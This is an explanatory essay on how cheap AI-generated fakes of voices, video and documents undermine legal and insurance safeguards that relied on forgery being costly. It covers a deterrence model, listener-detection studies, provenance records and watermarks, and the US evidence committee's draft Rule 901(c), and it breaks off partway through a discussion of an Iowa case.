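# Legal doctrines built on the assumption that imitating a person is costly

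## What does it mean for a law to rely on imitation being expensive?

Many legal safeguards work partly because a person's voice, face, handwriting, testimony or record of actions has been hard to fake. Courts admit recordings on fairly little proof, banks act on signatures, and public agencies treat letters from citizens as evidence of what citizens care about. The statutes and cases behind these practices seldom mention the difficulty of faking. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, has made faking easier and cheaper. For each rule, the question is how much of its protection came from that difficulty.

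*Authenticity of disclosed documents and AI* (Hopkins and Carvalho, 2026) describes a hypothetical collision at a roundabout. The driver of a red car is at fault, nobody is hurt, and a luxury blue car suffers about £10,000 of damage. The blue car's driver sues. During disclosure, when each side hands over its relevant documents, the red car's driver produces a fake dashcam video, made with OpenAI's video generator Sora, in which the blue car swerves into his. The blue car's driver protests that this never happened, but his insurer settles anyway.

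Ten years ago the same driver would probably have needed a visual-effects studio, or two matching cars and an empty road, to fake the clip, and either could have cost him much of what he hoped to save. The law forbade the fake then too, but it was largely the price that kept an ordinary driver from making one. The case is hypothetical, but the British insurer Aviva (2026) reports that fraudsters now use AI tools to fabricate accident scenes and images of damage for motor claims. The driver's clip is a deepfake, meaning audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered to appear to be a genuine record of a person or event. A fake's imitation cost is the money, time and skill needed to make it convincing.

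### Costs that act like laws

The legal scholar Harry Surden, in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), called this sort of protection a latent structural constraint. He built on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's point that law, prices, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world all restrain conduct by making it costlier. Surden called the physical and technical barriers structural constraints, and he divided them by whether anyone had intended them. An explicit structural constraint is deliberate, like encryption or a fence built to keep people out. A latent structural constraint is a cost that nobody designed. It arises when the limits of current technology make some conduct too laborious for people to engage in widely.

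Surden's example is the paper court file. One case can generate thousands of documents, some of which contain Social Security numbers or financial details. Anyone who wanted those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through them page by page. Few people would go to that trouble, so the people named in the files kept a good deal of anonymity without a rule forbidding the search. They lost that anonymity when courts put searchable records online, even though the documents were no more public than before.

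Lawmakers tend to overlook this kind of protection because, unlike a statute, it was never argued for or written down. Surden adds that as long as something keeps unwanted conduct at a tolerable level, officials have little reason to ask what it is. The absence of a statute is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers decided to leave people unprotected, since often nobody made a decision.

These constraints also fail differently from laws. Drivers often break speed limits and risk a fine afterwards, but software that caps a car at 100 miles an hour prevents them from going faster, without any need for police. Surden considers this prevention the strength of structural constraints. Their weakness, in his view, is that the protection can disappear abruptly once a technology removes the cost, much as if a legislature had repealed a law without a vote.

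Imitation fits this account with one adjustment. The cost of imitation never stopped forgery altogether, and laws against fraud, forgery and perjury existed alongside it. When the cost falls, those laws are the only protection left. Surden allows for this case and warns that the surviving rule may protect people less well than the old barrier did.

He proposes three questions for any new technology: which cost it reduces, which unwanted conduct that cost was holding back, and what else could restrain that conduct without restricting the technology's other uses. The third question matters because a high cost also prevents harmless conduct. The expense that kept the red car's driver from faking a crash also kept a student film-maker from putting one on screen.

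### When a forgery pays

How much a fall in cost matters depends on what else stands in the forger's way, and a small piece of economics makes that precise. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In the version of the model on FindLaw's reference pages, an offender with income W gains g if he escapes and loses f if the authorities convict him, which happens with probability P. The offence pays if

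P·U(W − f) + (1 − P)·U(W + g) > U(W),

where U stands for what a sum of money is worth to him. Suppose he values every pound equally. Then U and W drop out, and the condition becomes (1 − P)g − Pf > 0. A forger must also pay for the forgery, whether or not it works, so that cost goes on the right-hand side. In letters that suit forgery, a fake pays if

(1 − p)G − pS > C.

Here G is the gain, p the chance of detection, S the sanction and C the imitation cost. The sanction covers every consequence of being caught, including an order to pay the other side's legal costs, the judge's doubt about the rest of the forger's evidence and, in serious cases, prison.

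The figures below are illustrative. They take the £10,000 at stake in the roundabout case as the gain throughout.

| Situation | p | S | (1 − p)G − pS | C | Does the forgery pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive fake | 0.20 | £20,000 | £4,000 | £6,000 | No, it loses £2,000 |
| Cheap fake | 0.20 | £20,000 | £4,000 | £50 | Yes, by £3,950 |
| Cheap fake, better detection | 0.33 | £20,000 | about £50 | £50 | Breaks even |
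| Cheap fake, heavier sanction | 0.20 | £39,750 | £50 | £50 | Breaks even |
| Expensive fake, worse detection | 0.10 | £20,000 | £7,000 | £6,000 | Yes, by £1,000 |

When a fake cost £6,000, catching one forger in seven was enough to deter forgery, so a court that caught one in five did more than it needed to. At £50, the court must catch about one in three, or the sanction must nearly double, to make up for the deterrence lost when the price fell.

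With p at 0.2 and S at £20,000, a £6,000 forgery is worth making only if more than £12,500 is at stake, but a £50 forgery is worth making from about £5,060. Cheap imitation therefore makes forgery worthwhile in smaller, ordinary disputes, where neither side can easily afford an expert witness.

Better detection deters the forger more than a heavier sanction does. In the second row of the table, raising p by one per cent of its value costs him £60, while raising S by one per cent costs him £40, because detection takes away his gain as well as bringing the sanction. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment affects offending more than its severity does, and this form of the model is consistent with that view. Unfortunately, better fakes make detection harder.

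### More fakes, better fakes, easier denials

Cheap imitation does three separate things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others or make them worse.

A fall in C should produce more fakes. Hopkins and Carvalho reason this way, treating forgery as a good for which demand should rise because its price has dropped. The evidence from British insurers is mixed. Association of British Insurers figures, reported in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*, show that detected fraudulent claims fell 2.7 per cent to 93,900 in 2025, while their value rose 14 per cent. It is also unclear whether cheap fabrications have replaced the older, more expensive kind. Aviva sees fraudsters moving from staged collisions to exaggerated claims, but Recamara (2026), in *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud*, reports that staged crashes surged in 2025. Counts of detected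 fraud cannot settle whether fakes have increased, because they omit the fakes that succeed.

Fakes may also become harder to detect, so that p falls. This can happen without any change in price, and it can make even an expensive forgery worthwhile, as the last row of the table shows. In a survey behind Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026), 76 per cent of insurers said that manipulated media had grown more sophisticated. Verisk sells anti-fraud services to insurers, so it has an interest in the answer, and the insurer Admiral still describes many of the doctored images it receives as amateurish. Price and quality can change at different speeds. Quick screening suits a flood of bad fakes, but catching a few excellent ones takes evidence from outside the file, such as a witness or a second camera.

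The remaining effect is that genuine items become easier to deny, even when nobody has forged anything. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this the liar's dividend, meaning the advantage a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake when everyone knows that fakes exist. Denying a recording was always easy, but the denial used to fail because listeners knew how hard it was to fabricate one. It becomes more plausible as fabrication gets easier. Chesney and Citron also noticed that teaching the public about deepfakes, which is meant to help people spot them, leads people to doubt real recordings, a point that Jotwell's review of their article highlights.

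Insurers could lose useful evidence if people stop trusting video. In a case in Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026), a person claimed for injuries to themselves and their mother after a minor accident with an Admiral customer. The customer's dashcam showed that the other car had been empty, and the claim failed because people believed the footage. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off…*, reports that by September 2026 an investigations director at the British claims firm Woodgate & Clark was worried that people were dismissing genuine claim footage as AI. A stricter attitude to video would catch more drivers like the one in the red car, but it would also have made the false injury claim harder to disprove.

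### The legal terms

The party offering an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party resisting it is the opponent. Authentication is the proponent's task of showing that the item is what he says it is. For example, he may have to show that a video was recorded by a particular camera and shows a particular collision. Authentication does not establish that the item shows everything relevant, since a genuine video can begin a second too late.

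How much the proponent must show depends on the standard of proof. To authenticate a video, American courts generally require only evidence sufficient to support a finding, meaning that a reasonable jury could find the video genuine. A judge who thinks the video is probably fake can therefore still let the jury see it, and the jury may reject it. If the judge instead had to decide whether the video was genuine by a preponderance of the evidence, a more demanding standard that means more likely than not, the judge would exclude it.

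English civil procedure applies a presumption of authenticity to disclosed documents, treating them as genuine unless the party who did not produce them challenges them. Hopkins and Carvalho find three justifications for this presumption: parties do not generally rely on documents they know to be fabricated, a convincing forgery is expensive, and a forger who is caught faces severe consequences.

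### Where the model stops

The deterrence condition includes only two of those grounds, expense (C) and the expected penalty for discovery (pS). It leaves out the observation that most people do not forge, which may matter more than either. An honest driver does not fake a video even when the cost falls to £50, or to nothing. Cheaper imitation changes the conduct of those whom cost alone deterred, and the condition does not include how many of them there are.

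Verisk (2026) surveyed 1,000 American consumers between December 2025 and January 2026. One in three said they would consider digitally altering an image or document to strengthen an insurance claim, as did 55 per cent of Generation Z. This is only a rough guide to behaviour, since people who would consider it may never do it, and some may have been thinking only of brightening a dark photograph. Still, the figures suggest that honesty is less fixed than the model implies by leaving it out. Hughes (2026), in *Axa’s Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*, reports that Karl Parr, a claims director at the insurer Axa, wants to make opportunistic insurance fraud socially unacceptable. In Surden's scheme, this is an attempt to strengthen a norm as a structural constraint weakens. It may be difficult, because editing a picture on a phone does not feel much like hiring a forger.

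Other forgers seem to give little thought to the chance of being caught. The insurer Admiral has caught claimants who submitted one damaged car twice with different number plates, and others who sent in photographs of broken luggage from the internet. A heavier penalty will do little to deter such people, although a routine check for reused images may stop their claims.

The gain, G, can also change. A forged clip is worth £10,000 to the red car's driver only while insurers and judges trust dashcam clips. If enough people forge them, that trust will weaken, G will fall, and forging will pay less than the table suggests. But genuine clips will also lose value, and the driver of the blue car may have no other evidence.

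## How cheap has it become to imitate a person, and can anyone tell?

The imitation cost (C) and the chance of detection (p) in the deterrence condition both depend heavily on technology. Researchers have measured both for the human voice, but the evidence on faces, handwriting and prose is more uneven.

### What a fake takes

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Paul Carpenter, a magician, had made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Steven Kramer, a political consultant behind the call, received a $6 million fine and faced two dozen criminal charges, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025).

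A voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, can be made from a small amount of recorded speech. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people from recordings of two prompts each. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used about four minutes of speech per person. Anyone who has recorded a podcast has probably published more than that.

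Recorded video is now quick to fake as well. According to Digital Watch's *Report calls for new regulations as AI deepfakes threaten legal evidence*, tools such as Sora 2 let users create persuasive simulations in moments.

Imitating someone on a live video call is harder than in a recording. Someone making a recording can discard a bad take, as Lavan and colleagues did when a generated sentence contained an audible fault. On a live call, the impostor can't redo a mistake, and the false face and voice must respond to whatever the other person says. But the other person has little help in spotting the imitation, because detection software largely works on finished files and does not run during a call, as Barrington and colleagues note. Hanging up and calling a known number is a better check than listening more closely.

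Handwriting on paper keeps more of its old protection against imitation. An office that accepts scans may accept a picture of a signature, but a document examiner can inspect the ink, pressure marks and stroke order on an original will. A writing style has no such physical trace, and imitating one with samples of the person's writing and a general-purpose chatbot costs almost nothing. The imitator may still lack the facts, so an email in exactly the right tone can mention a meeting that never happened.

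Singing is also hard to copy in full. *When voices can be cloned* distinguishes a singer's recognisable timbre from the phrasing, dynamics and timing of a performance. Current models can reproduce the timbre with high fidelity under controlled conditions, but a copy of it does not necessarily include the other features.

### Whether people can tell

Barrington and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 604 listeners. In one, 304 people heard two clips back to back and decided whether the same person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic, so they were in roughly the position of someone answering the phone. The median listener judged two genuine clips of one speaker to be the same person every time, and judged a genuine clip and a clone of that speaker to be the same person 83 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with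 similar voices, the median listener mistook them for the same person on only 11 per cent of trials.

The other 300 listeners were in a position closer to that of a juror who has just heard one side call a recording fake. They knew that some clips were synthetic, heard examples of both kinds, and judged one clip at a time. They correctly identified 67.4 per cent of the genuine voices and 60.8 per cent of the clones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than guessing on the clones. They did better on longer clips, but the average clip lasted only about five seconds, and the voices belonged to strangers. Someone listening to a minute of a spouse's voice may do better.

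Lavan and colleagues asked 50 listeners to judge 40 human voices alongside clones of them, and another 50 to judge the same human voices alongside synthetic voices not modelled on any particular person. The clones could sound as real as the human recordings but did not sound more real, whereas people in other experiments have judged AI-generated faces to be more real than human ones. Listeners rated both kinds of synthetic voice as more dominant than the human voices, and some synthetic voices as more trustworthy. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, human and synthetic, which took away clues that listeners might use in ordinary life.

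They collected those answers in October 2024, and listeners have done worse in newer research. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and scored below chance on average. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional expression, which speech systems increasingly reproduce, and they often mistook human recordings for artificial ones.

In a study aimed at courts, Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 participants, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). Participants did slightly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. Legal training made no difference,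 and participants felt most confident about the kind of material they judged worst.

A score below chance means that the signs people rely on mislead them. These participants accepted synthetic images and audio too readily, which helps a forger, and dismissed genuine video and text too readily, which helps anyone who wants to deny a real recording. Because people already doubt some genuine material without prompting, the liar's dividend does not depend on a clever lawyer.

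The test used only twenty-eight items, so a few odd-looking genuine clips could have pulled the score down. The participants also judged each item by itself, whereas a court has witnesses and other documents. Context and familiarity with the speaker may help a good deal. Barrington and colleagues cite an experiment in which people told real political speeches from fabricated ones with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and note that most listeners know such speakers well.

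In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make the listeners better at identifying it. The study cites this gap as a reason to develop more specialised training. For now, a short course for judges or bank staff looks like a weak safeguard.

### What a verdict of "fake" is worth

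In the roundabout example, a £50 forgery stopped being profitable once the court caught about one in three. Listeners recognise 61 per cent of clones, which is well above that rate, but they also mistake about one genuine voice in three for an AI-generated one, and no court could punish people on that basis. The p in the deterrence condition is the chance that somebody proves the forgery, which is much lower than the chance that somebody suspects it.

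The useful measure is how much a verdict of "fake" should change a judge's mind. In the second Barrington experiment, listeners said "AI" to 60.8 per cent of clones and 32.6 per cent of genuine voices. The ratio is about 1.9, so a verdict of "AI" should slightly less than double the odds that a recording is fake. The final odds also depend on how common fakes were to begin with. In the table below, the listener's column uses these measured rates. The two software columns use invented rates for a single detector, which flags 95 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of genuine files in the laboratory, but 80 per cent and 20 per cent on everyday files.

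| Share of recordings that are fake | Chance of a fake after a listener says "AI" | After the detector flags it, everyday rates | After the detector flags it, laboratory rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |

If one recording in twenty is fake, even the laboratory version of the detector is wrong about half the files it flags. Hany Farid, the digital forensics researcher who co-wrote the voice clone study, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. On that estimate, a viral clip belongs in the bottom row. A call that a bank recorded on its own system and has kept ever since belongs above the top row, so a detector that flagged it would usually be wrong.

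Detectors tend to be less accurate outside the laboratory. A developer tests a detector on clean files from existing generators, but the clip that reaches a court may have come from a model the developer has never seen and lost quality each time someone forwarded it through a messaging app. Forgers can also adapt to a detector once they know about it.

Using both a human listener and a detection program to check a voice may help less than expected. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports a comparison in which human listeners and machine detectors had overlapping strengths and weaknesses. When both fail on the same clips, their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

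A court also has to understand why a program flagged a file. Axios reported that Joseph Pochron, a digital investigator at Nardello & Co., told a symposium in July 2025 that users could not see how any AI verification tool on the market reached its percentage score. An expert who cannot explain a score will struggle under cross-examination, and the other side can often find a tool that gives a different one. Pochron's team had begun to transcribe suspect audio and compare its sentence structure with patterns common in AI writing, but he did not expect that method to last.

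### What the rules committee heard

On 15 October 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the American federal rules of evidence, opened its Boston meeting with a panel on deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports what the two company panellists said. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting them would exist in the future. She added that there is no universal way to verify content because each company runs its own watermarking system, and that these systems will improve but not become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material, and that this output takes little money or time to produce.

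Norder's point about people fits the experiments. Anderson's claim is much stronger, and it is a forecast. Reliable detectors may still be possible even if today's are unreliable, and a court needs only a method that works on the file in front of it. Both panellists know the subject well. Anderson works with an industry group on provenance, and Norder has assessed how watermarks survive ordinary handling. Their companies also have an interest in labelling, which becomes more important if detection fails. Brinsa considers the warning honest but treats it as a prediction rather than a proof.

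The panel also included independent experts Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University and James Horan of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as well as a forensic expert witness and a litigation specialist from the federal defender system. Brinsa observes that news coverage focused on the industry's warning. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) is an example.

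Before the meeting, Farid warned in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that lawyers could claim that genuine police body camera footage was doctored, and that people might believe the claim where they distrust the police. He also pointed out that courts have adapted to new media before. When photographs and video first appeared as evidence, judges often asked for the negatives or examined the timestamps to check where the images had come from. The newer proposals try to make the same check possible for digital files.

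### Provenance records and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard for provenance records, which describe how, when and with what device a file was made and changed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*, the coalition's members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A camera or editing program writes the record, computes a short number from the file's contents, and signs the record and number together with a cryptographic signature. Anyone with the right software can later recompute the number and check the signature. If someone has changed the file without recording it, the numbers will not match.

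A valid record is good evidence of where a file came from, but it does not show that the scene was real, because a driver can film a staged collision with a genuine camera. It also does not help in the great majority of disputes, where the file has no record. Older devices never wrote one, and a screenshot or forwarded copy may lose it. A forger does not need to fake a record, since he can offer a file without one and say that his phone was old.

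The more genuine clips carry a valid record, the more strongly a missing record suggests a fake. Suppose that one genuine clip in ten carries a valid record and no fake does. A missing record then raises the odds of a fake by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, because all the fakes and 90 per cent of the genuine clips lack one. If 95 per cent of genuine clips carried a record, the factor would be 1/0.05, or 20. Missing records would then expose many forgers, but they would also cast suspicion on honest people with old phones. Brinsa adds that a file's history usually belongs to someone, often a company, so the party with better access to those records will have an advantage.

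A watermark is a signal within the content itself that marks it as AI-made, whereas a C2PA record is information attached to the file. In a statement that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre published, OpenAI said that it put both on videos that users downloaded from Sora, and that it kept internal systems for determining whether a video had come from its own tools. In Surden's terms, these are explicit structural constraints that companies have built in place of an earlier constraint, the difficulty of making a video. They bind only the users of companies that build them. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that AI produced a clip, but a clip with no detected watermark may still have come from a generator that adds none, or may carry one that the court's software cannot read.

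Text can carry a watermark too. A language model chooses each next word, or piece of a word, by probability, and a company can tilt those choices slightly so that a long passage shows a statistical pattern. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt in August 2026, describes Anthropic's decision to do this for its model Claude in response to the EU's AI Act, and says that Google already appeared to be doing something similar. He objects that the burden falls mostly on people who use the tools properly. The mark can show a court that a model produced the words, but not that they were forged, because a man who asked a chatbot to tidy up his own letter would leave the same mark as someone who used one to forge a letter in his name.

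Farid has proposed a check that would work even if the file itself no longer showed where it came from. At a webinar reported by GovTech, he suggested that AI companies store a unique fingerprint of every image they generate, with details of when they made it and for whom. A court could then ask OpenAI or Midjourney, an image-generation company, whether a disputed picture was one of theirs. A match would nearly settle whether the picture was AI-generated, and might identify the forger as well. If no company with such a register found a match, the picture could still have come from a model run on someone's own computer, where nobody records the output.

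## Do the court rules for admitting recordings still work?

When neither listeners nor software can reliably tell whether a recording is real, the outcome of a lawsuit may depend on who has to prove what. In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets that burden, and state courts often use the federal rules as a model. The rules date from 1975, when making a convincing recording of words a person had never said took a gifted mimic or painstaking tape editing.

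### One disputed phone call

In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in a federal court in Virginia, the plaintiff was trying to enforce a settlement agreement and said that the defendant was speaking in an audio clip of a phone conversation. The defendant said that the clip was a deepfake. The May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) includes a memo describing the case by Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee as its reporter.

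Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is genuine. This low standard does little harm as long as few people can make a fake that would meet it.

Rule 901(b) then gives examples of sufficient evidence, two of which suit a phone call. Under 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that the clip is genuine, for instance because she was on the line. Under 901(b)(5), anyone who has heard the speaker's voice at any time, in circumstances that connect the voice with him, can give an opinion that the voice is his. This witness needs no training and need not have heard the call. In *Burnley*, the court held a hearing and accepted the clip on the testimony of someone who knew the defendant's voice. It cited 901(b)(1), although the witness gave the kind of opinion that 901(b)(5) describes.

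Testimony from a witness who only knows a man's voice depends more on imitation being hard than testimony from someone who was on the call. The person on the call compares the clip with her memory of the conversation, which a forger cannot alter, though she may miss one changed word. The other witness has to infer from the sound of the clip that the man spoke the words. That inference was sound when the main alternative was another person with a similar voice.

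The voice experiments by Barrington and colleagues give a rough idea of how much weaker a witness's identification of a voice has become as evidence. A witness who does as well as their median listener is about nine times as likely to say "that's his voice" about a genuine clip as about a soundalike, but only 1.2 times as likely to say it about a genuine clip as about a clone.

Suppose a judge has heard all the other evidence and puts the chance that the clip is genuine at 40 per cent. The witness's identification of the voice raises that chance to about 86 per cent if the alternative is a soundalike, but only to about 45 per cent if it is a clone. A witness who has known the speaker for years may do better, but Rule 901(b)(5) does not require such long familiarity.

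### Matching the details

The party offering a recording can also authenticate it by its contents and circumstances. In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case, one side offered videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child, in a room whose furniture matched the real one. In February 2026 New York's highest court held, by four votes to three, that the matching furniture did not authenticate the videos. The majority reasoned that most fabricated videos start from real pictures of real places, so a matching room is now weak evidence that a video is real. It also cited the technical skills of a party who had had custody of the videos.

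The majority was right that AI makes matching details weaker evidence, but the effect is smaller for some details than for others. A forger with a photograph of the room can use AI to copy the furniture easily. He still has to know what the room looks like, and AI does not make private facts easier to learn. A match is therefore stronger evidence when fewer people could have known the detail.

The dissenters objected that nobody had offered evidence that these particular videos were fake. Judge Madeline Singas argued that the majority would make the party offering a video disprove fabrication, apparently with an expert, whenever the other side raised the possibility. Judge Shirley Troutman asked how that party could do so if circumstantial evidence no longer counted.

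Rule 901(b)(9) lets a proponent authenticate a recording by showing that the process or system that made it produces accurate results. This method depends less on imitation being difficult. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant in California claimed that wiretap recordings were altered or AI-made and asked to inspect the equipment. The judge refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings through 901(b)(9). The method works for an organisation that records routinely, keeps its files and has the court's trust, but someone who recorded one call on a phone has no such system to describe.

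### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for claims that someone made an item with generative AI. The text and an explanatory note appear in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman.

The opponent must first offer evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. If the opponent merely asserts that the item is a deepfake, the judge does not open an inquiry and the ordinary standard applies.

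If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. One sentence of the May report puts this burden on the opponent, but the draft rule shows that this is a mistake. At this stage, the examples in Rule 901(b) are no longer enough. According to the note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a person who knows the speaker may sincerely mistake a fake for the real thing.

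| The judge's view of a challenged clip | Rule 901 now | Draft Rule 901(c), after the opponent's showing |
|---|---|---|
| No reasonable jury could find it genuine | Excluded | Excluded |
| Probably fake, but a reasonable jury could find it genuine | Admitted | Excluded |
| Probably genuine | Admitted | Admitted |

If the judge admits the recording, the opponent can still tell the jury that it is fake. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, where the judge first rules on whether the police coerced it and the defendant may then argue coercion to the jury.

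The draft also covers items that courts otherwise accept without a supporting witness, such as newspapers. It requires the opponent to give notice before trial so that the proponent has time to respond, though the judge can waive this requirement.

Capra thinks the draft would have changed the outcome of both *Burnley* and *M.S.* In *Burnley*, recognition of a voice would not have been enough to admit the recording once the defendant had credibly challenged it. In *M.S.*, the court would have admitted the videos under the ordinary standard unless the opponent had produced some evidence of fabrication.

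### What counts as evidence of a fake?

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, asked how an opponent could make the first showing if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but thought the opponent could point to other signs, such as the device an item came from or its position among genuine files.

Furman worried instead that the showing might be too easy, because a defendant could swear that he was not the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient, and that a bare claim would not be enough.

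Furman's worry seems the stronger of the two. "Sufficient to support a finding" is a low standard for opponents as well as proponents. If a defendant swears he never made a call, a jury that believes him can reasonably conclude that somebody faked the recording. A lying defendant can swear this too, and he risks only a perjury charge, which may seem minor beside the charge he already faces.

Judges could demand more from a person who claims a recording is fake, such as proof of a technical fault in the file. That would block many false claims, but also true ones from people whose voices had been cloned well. Evidence from outside the recording seems a fairer test. Phone company records may show no call at that time, or a witness may place the supposed speaker somewhere else. A rule or note that listed such evidence would give judges more guidance than the current draft.

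The restriction to generative AI also causes trouble, because a person who knows only that he never said the words cannot tell which method the forger used. The current draft leaves out recordings spliced by hand or performed by an impressionist. An earlier version, which the committee considered in November 2024, covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

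Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee that oversees the evidence committee, asked why the heavier burden should apply only to AI fakes. Furman suggested covering all fakery, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra preferred to keep the limit, because a general rule would disturb settled law on matters such as social media evidence, and because AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect than older fakes. If the rule exists because some fakes are easy to make and hard to detect, a definition of generative AI identifies those fakes only roughly, and it may do so less well as editing tools change.

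### Why the rule is still a draft

The committee has worked on deepfakes since 2023 and largely agrees on what a rule should contain, but its members disagree about whether to adopt one. On 7 May 2026 it decided not to publish the draft for comment but to keep refining it, so that a rule would be ready if courts came to need one.

One member called the rule premature and pointed out that anyone who offers a deepfake to a court commits a crime. Another said that forgeries have always been hard to detect and that judges have long handled them. Shapiro feared that a special rule would encourage parties to raise deepfake claims, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also doubted that judges would hold criminal defendants to the notice requirement. A colleague imagined a defendant playing a fake video of a prosecution witness mid-trial, before the government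 knew it existed.

The committee's federal public defender, however, wanted to publish the draft and address the problem early. Furman argued that AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to jurors as sound or video.

The criminal penalty is a weaker reason for waiting than it appears. It is part of S in the deterrence condition, so it deters only in proportion to the chance of detection, and the problem facing the committee is that detection is poor.

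Keeping a draft in reserve saves drafting time, but the rule would still take more than two years to come into force. Furman told the members that a rule published in the summer of 2026 would take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest, because it must first go through public comment and approval by several bodies, including the Supreme Court.

### Fifteen judges out of 931

The committee gave weight to a survey of all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. About 45 per cent replied. Of those 931 judges, 15 (1.6 per cent) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82 per cent said they would want some initial showing before they considered a claim of fabrication. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, simply calling a recording a deepfake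 would therefore not be enough in most federal courtrooms. But a narrow majority of the judges who had not encountered such a challenge thought the rules should change.

The survey is good evidence that federal judges seldom hear the argument. It is much weaker evidence of how often people offer fakes, because it counts challenges. That count includes false accusations against genuine videos but misses forgeries that nobody questioned. A case like the roundabout collision, where the insurer settled, would never reach a judge.

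It also left out the state courts, where Furman expects the problem to appear first, for example in family cases. *M.S.* was one such case, and several other early disputes also come from state courts. Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, wrote to the committee about a related rule for acknowledged AI output and warned that trial judges often settle such questions without a written opinion. The same is probably true of challenges to recordings, so a search of published decisions would miss many of them.

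The Department of Justice has begun a separate survey of administrative law judges, who decide benefits claims and hear many people who have no lawyer. The survey covers all kinds of fabricated evidence, including documents made with ordinary word processors, and may provide more information about small, routine forgeries.

One answer to the judges' survey describes harm that Rule 901 could not have prevented. A defendant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audio or video evidence that had led to someone else's indictment. The deepfake question arose only at sentencing, and no court decided whether AI had played a part. The rules on admitting evidence do not bind a grand jury, which hears the prosecution's side in private, so the accused person could not challenge the recordings before he was indicted. A stricter Rule 901 would have helped him only at trial.

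### After the Boston meeting

The committee spent part of its October 2026 meeting in Boston hearing from experts and litigators, partly to learn whether the draft was needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate and defence interests, had asked the committee the same question in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

That meeting could not release the draft for public comment, because publication needs approval from the Standing Committee, which next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. On the timetable Furman gave in May, publication in summer 2027 would mean a rule in December 2029. Even that date may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the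 AI evidence project.

### When the recording is genuine

In the meantime, courts have dealt reasonably well with unsupported claims that a recording is a deepfake. In *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on 9 October 2026, a woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not reconstruct the video's digital history.

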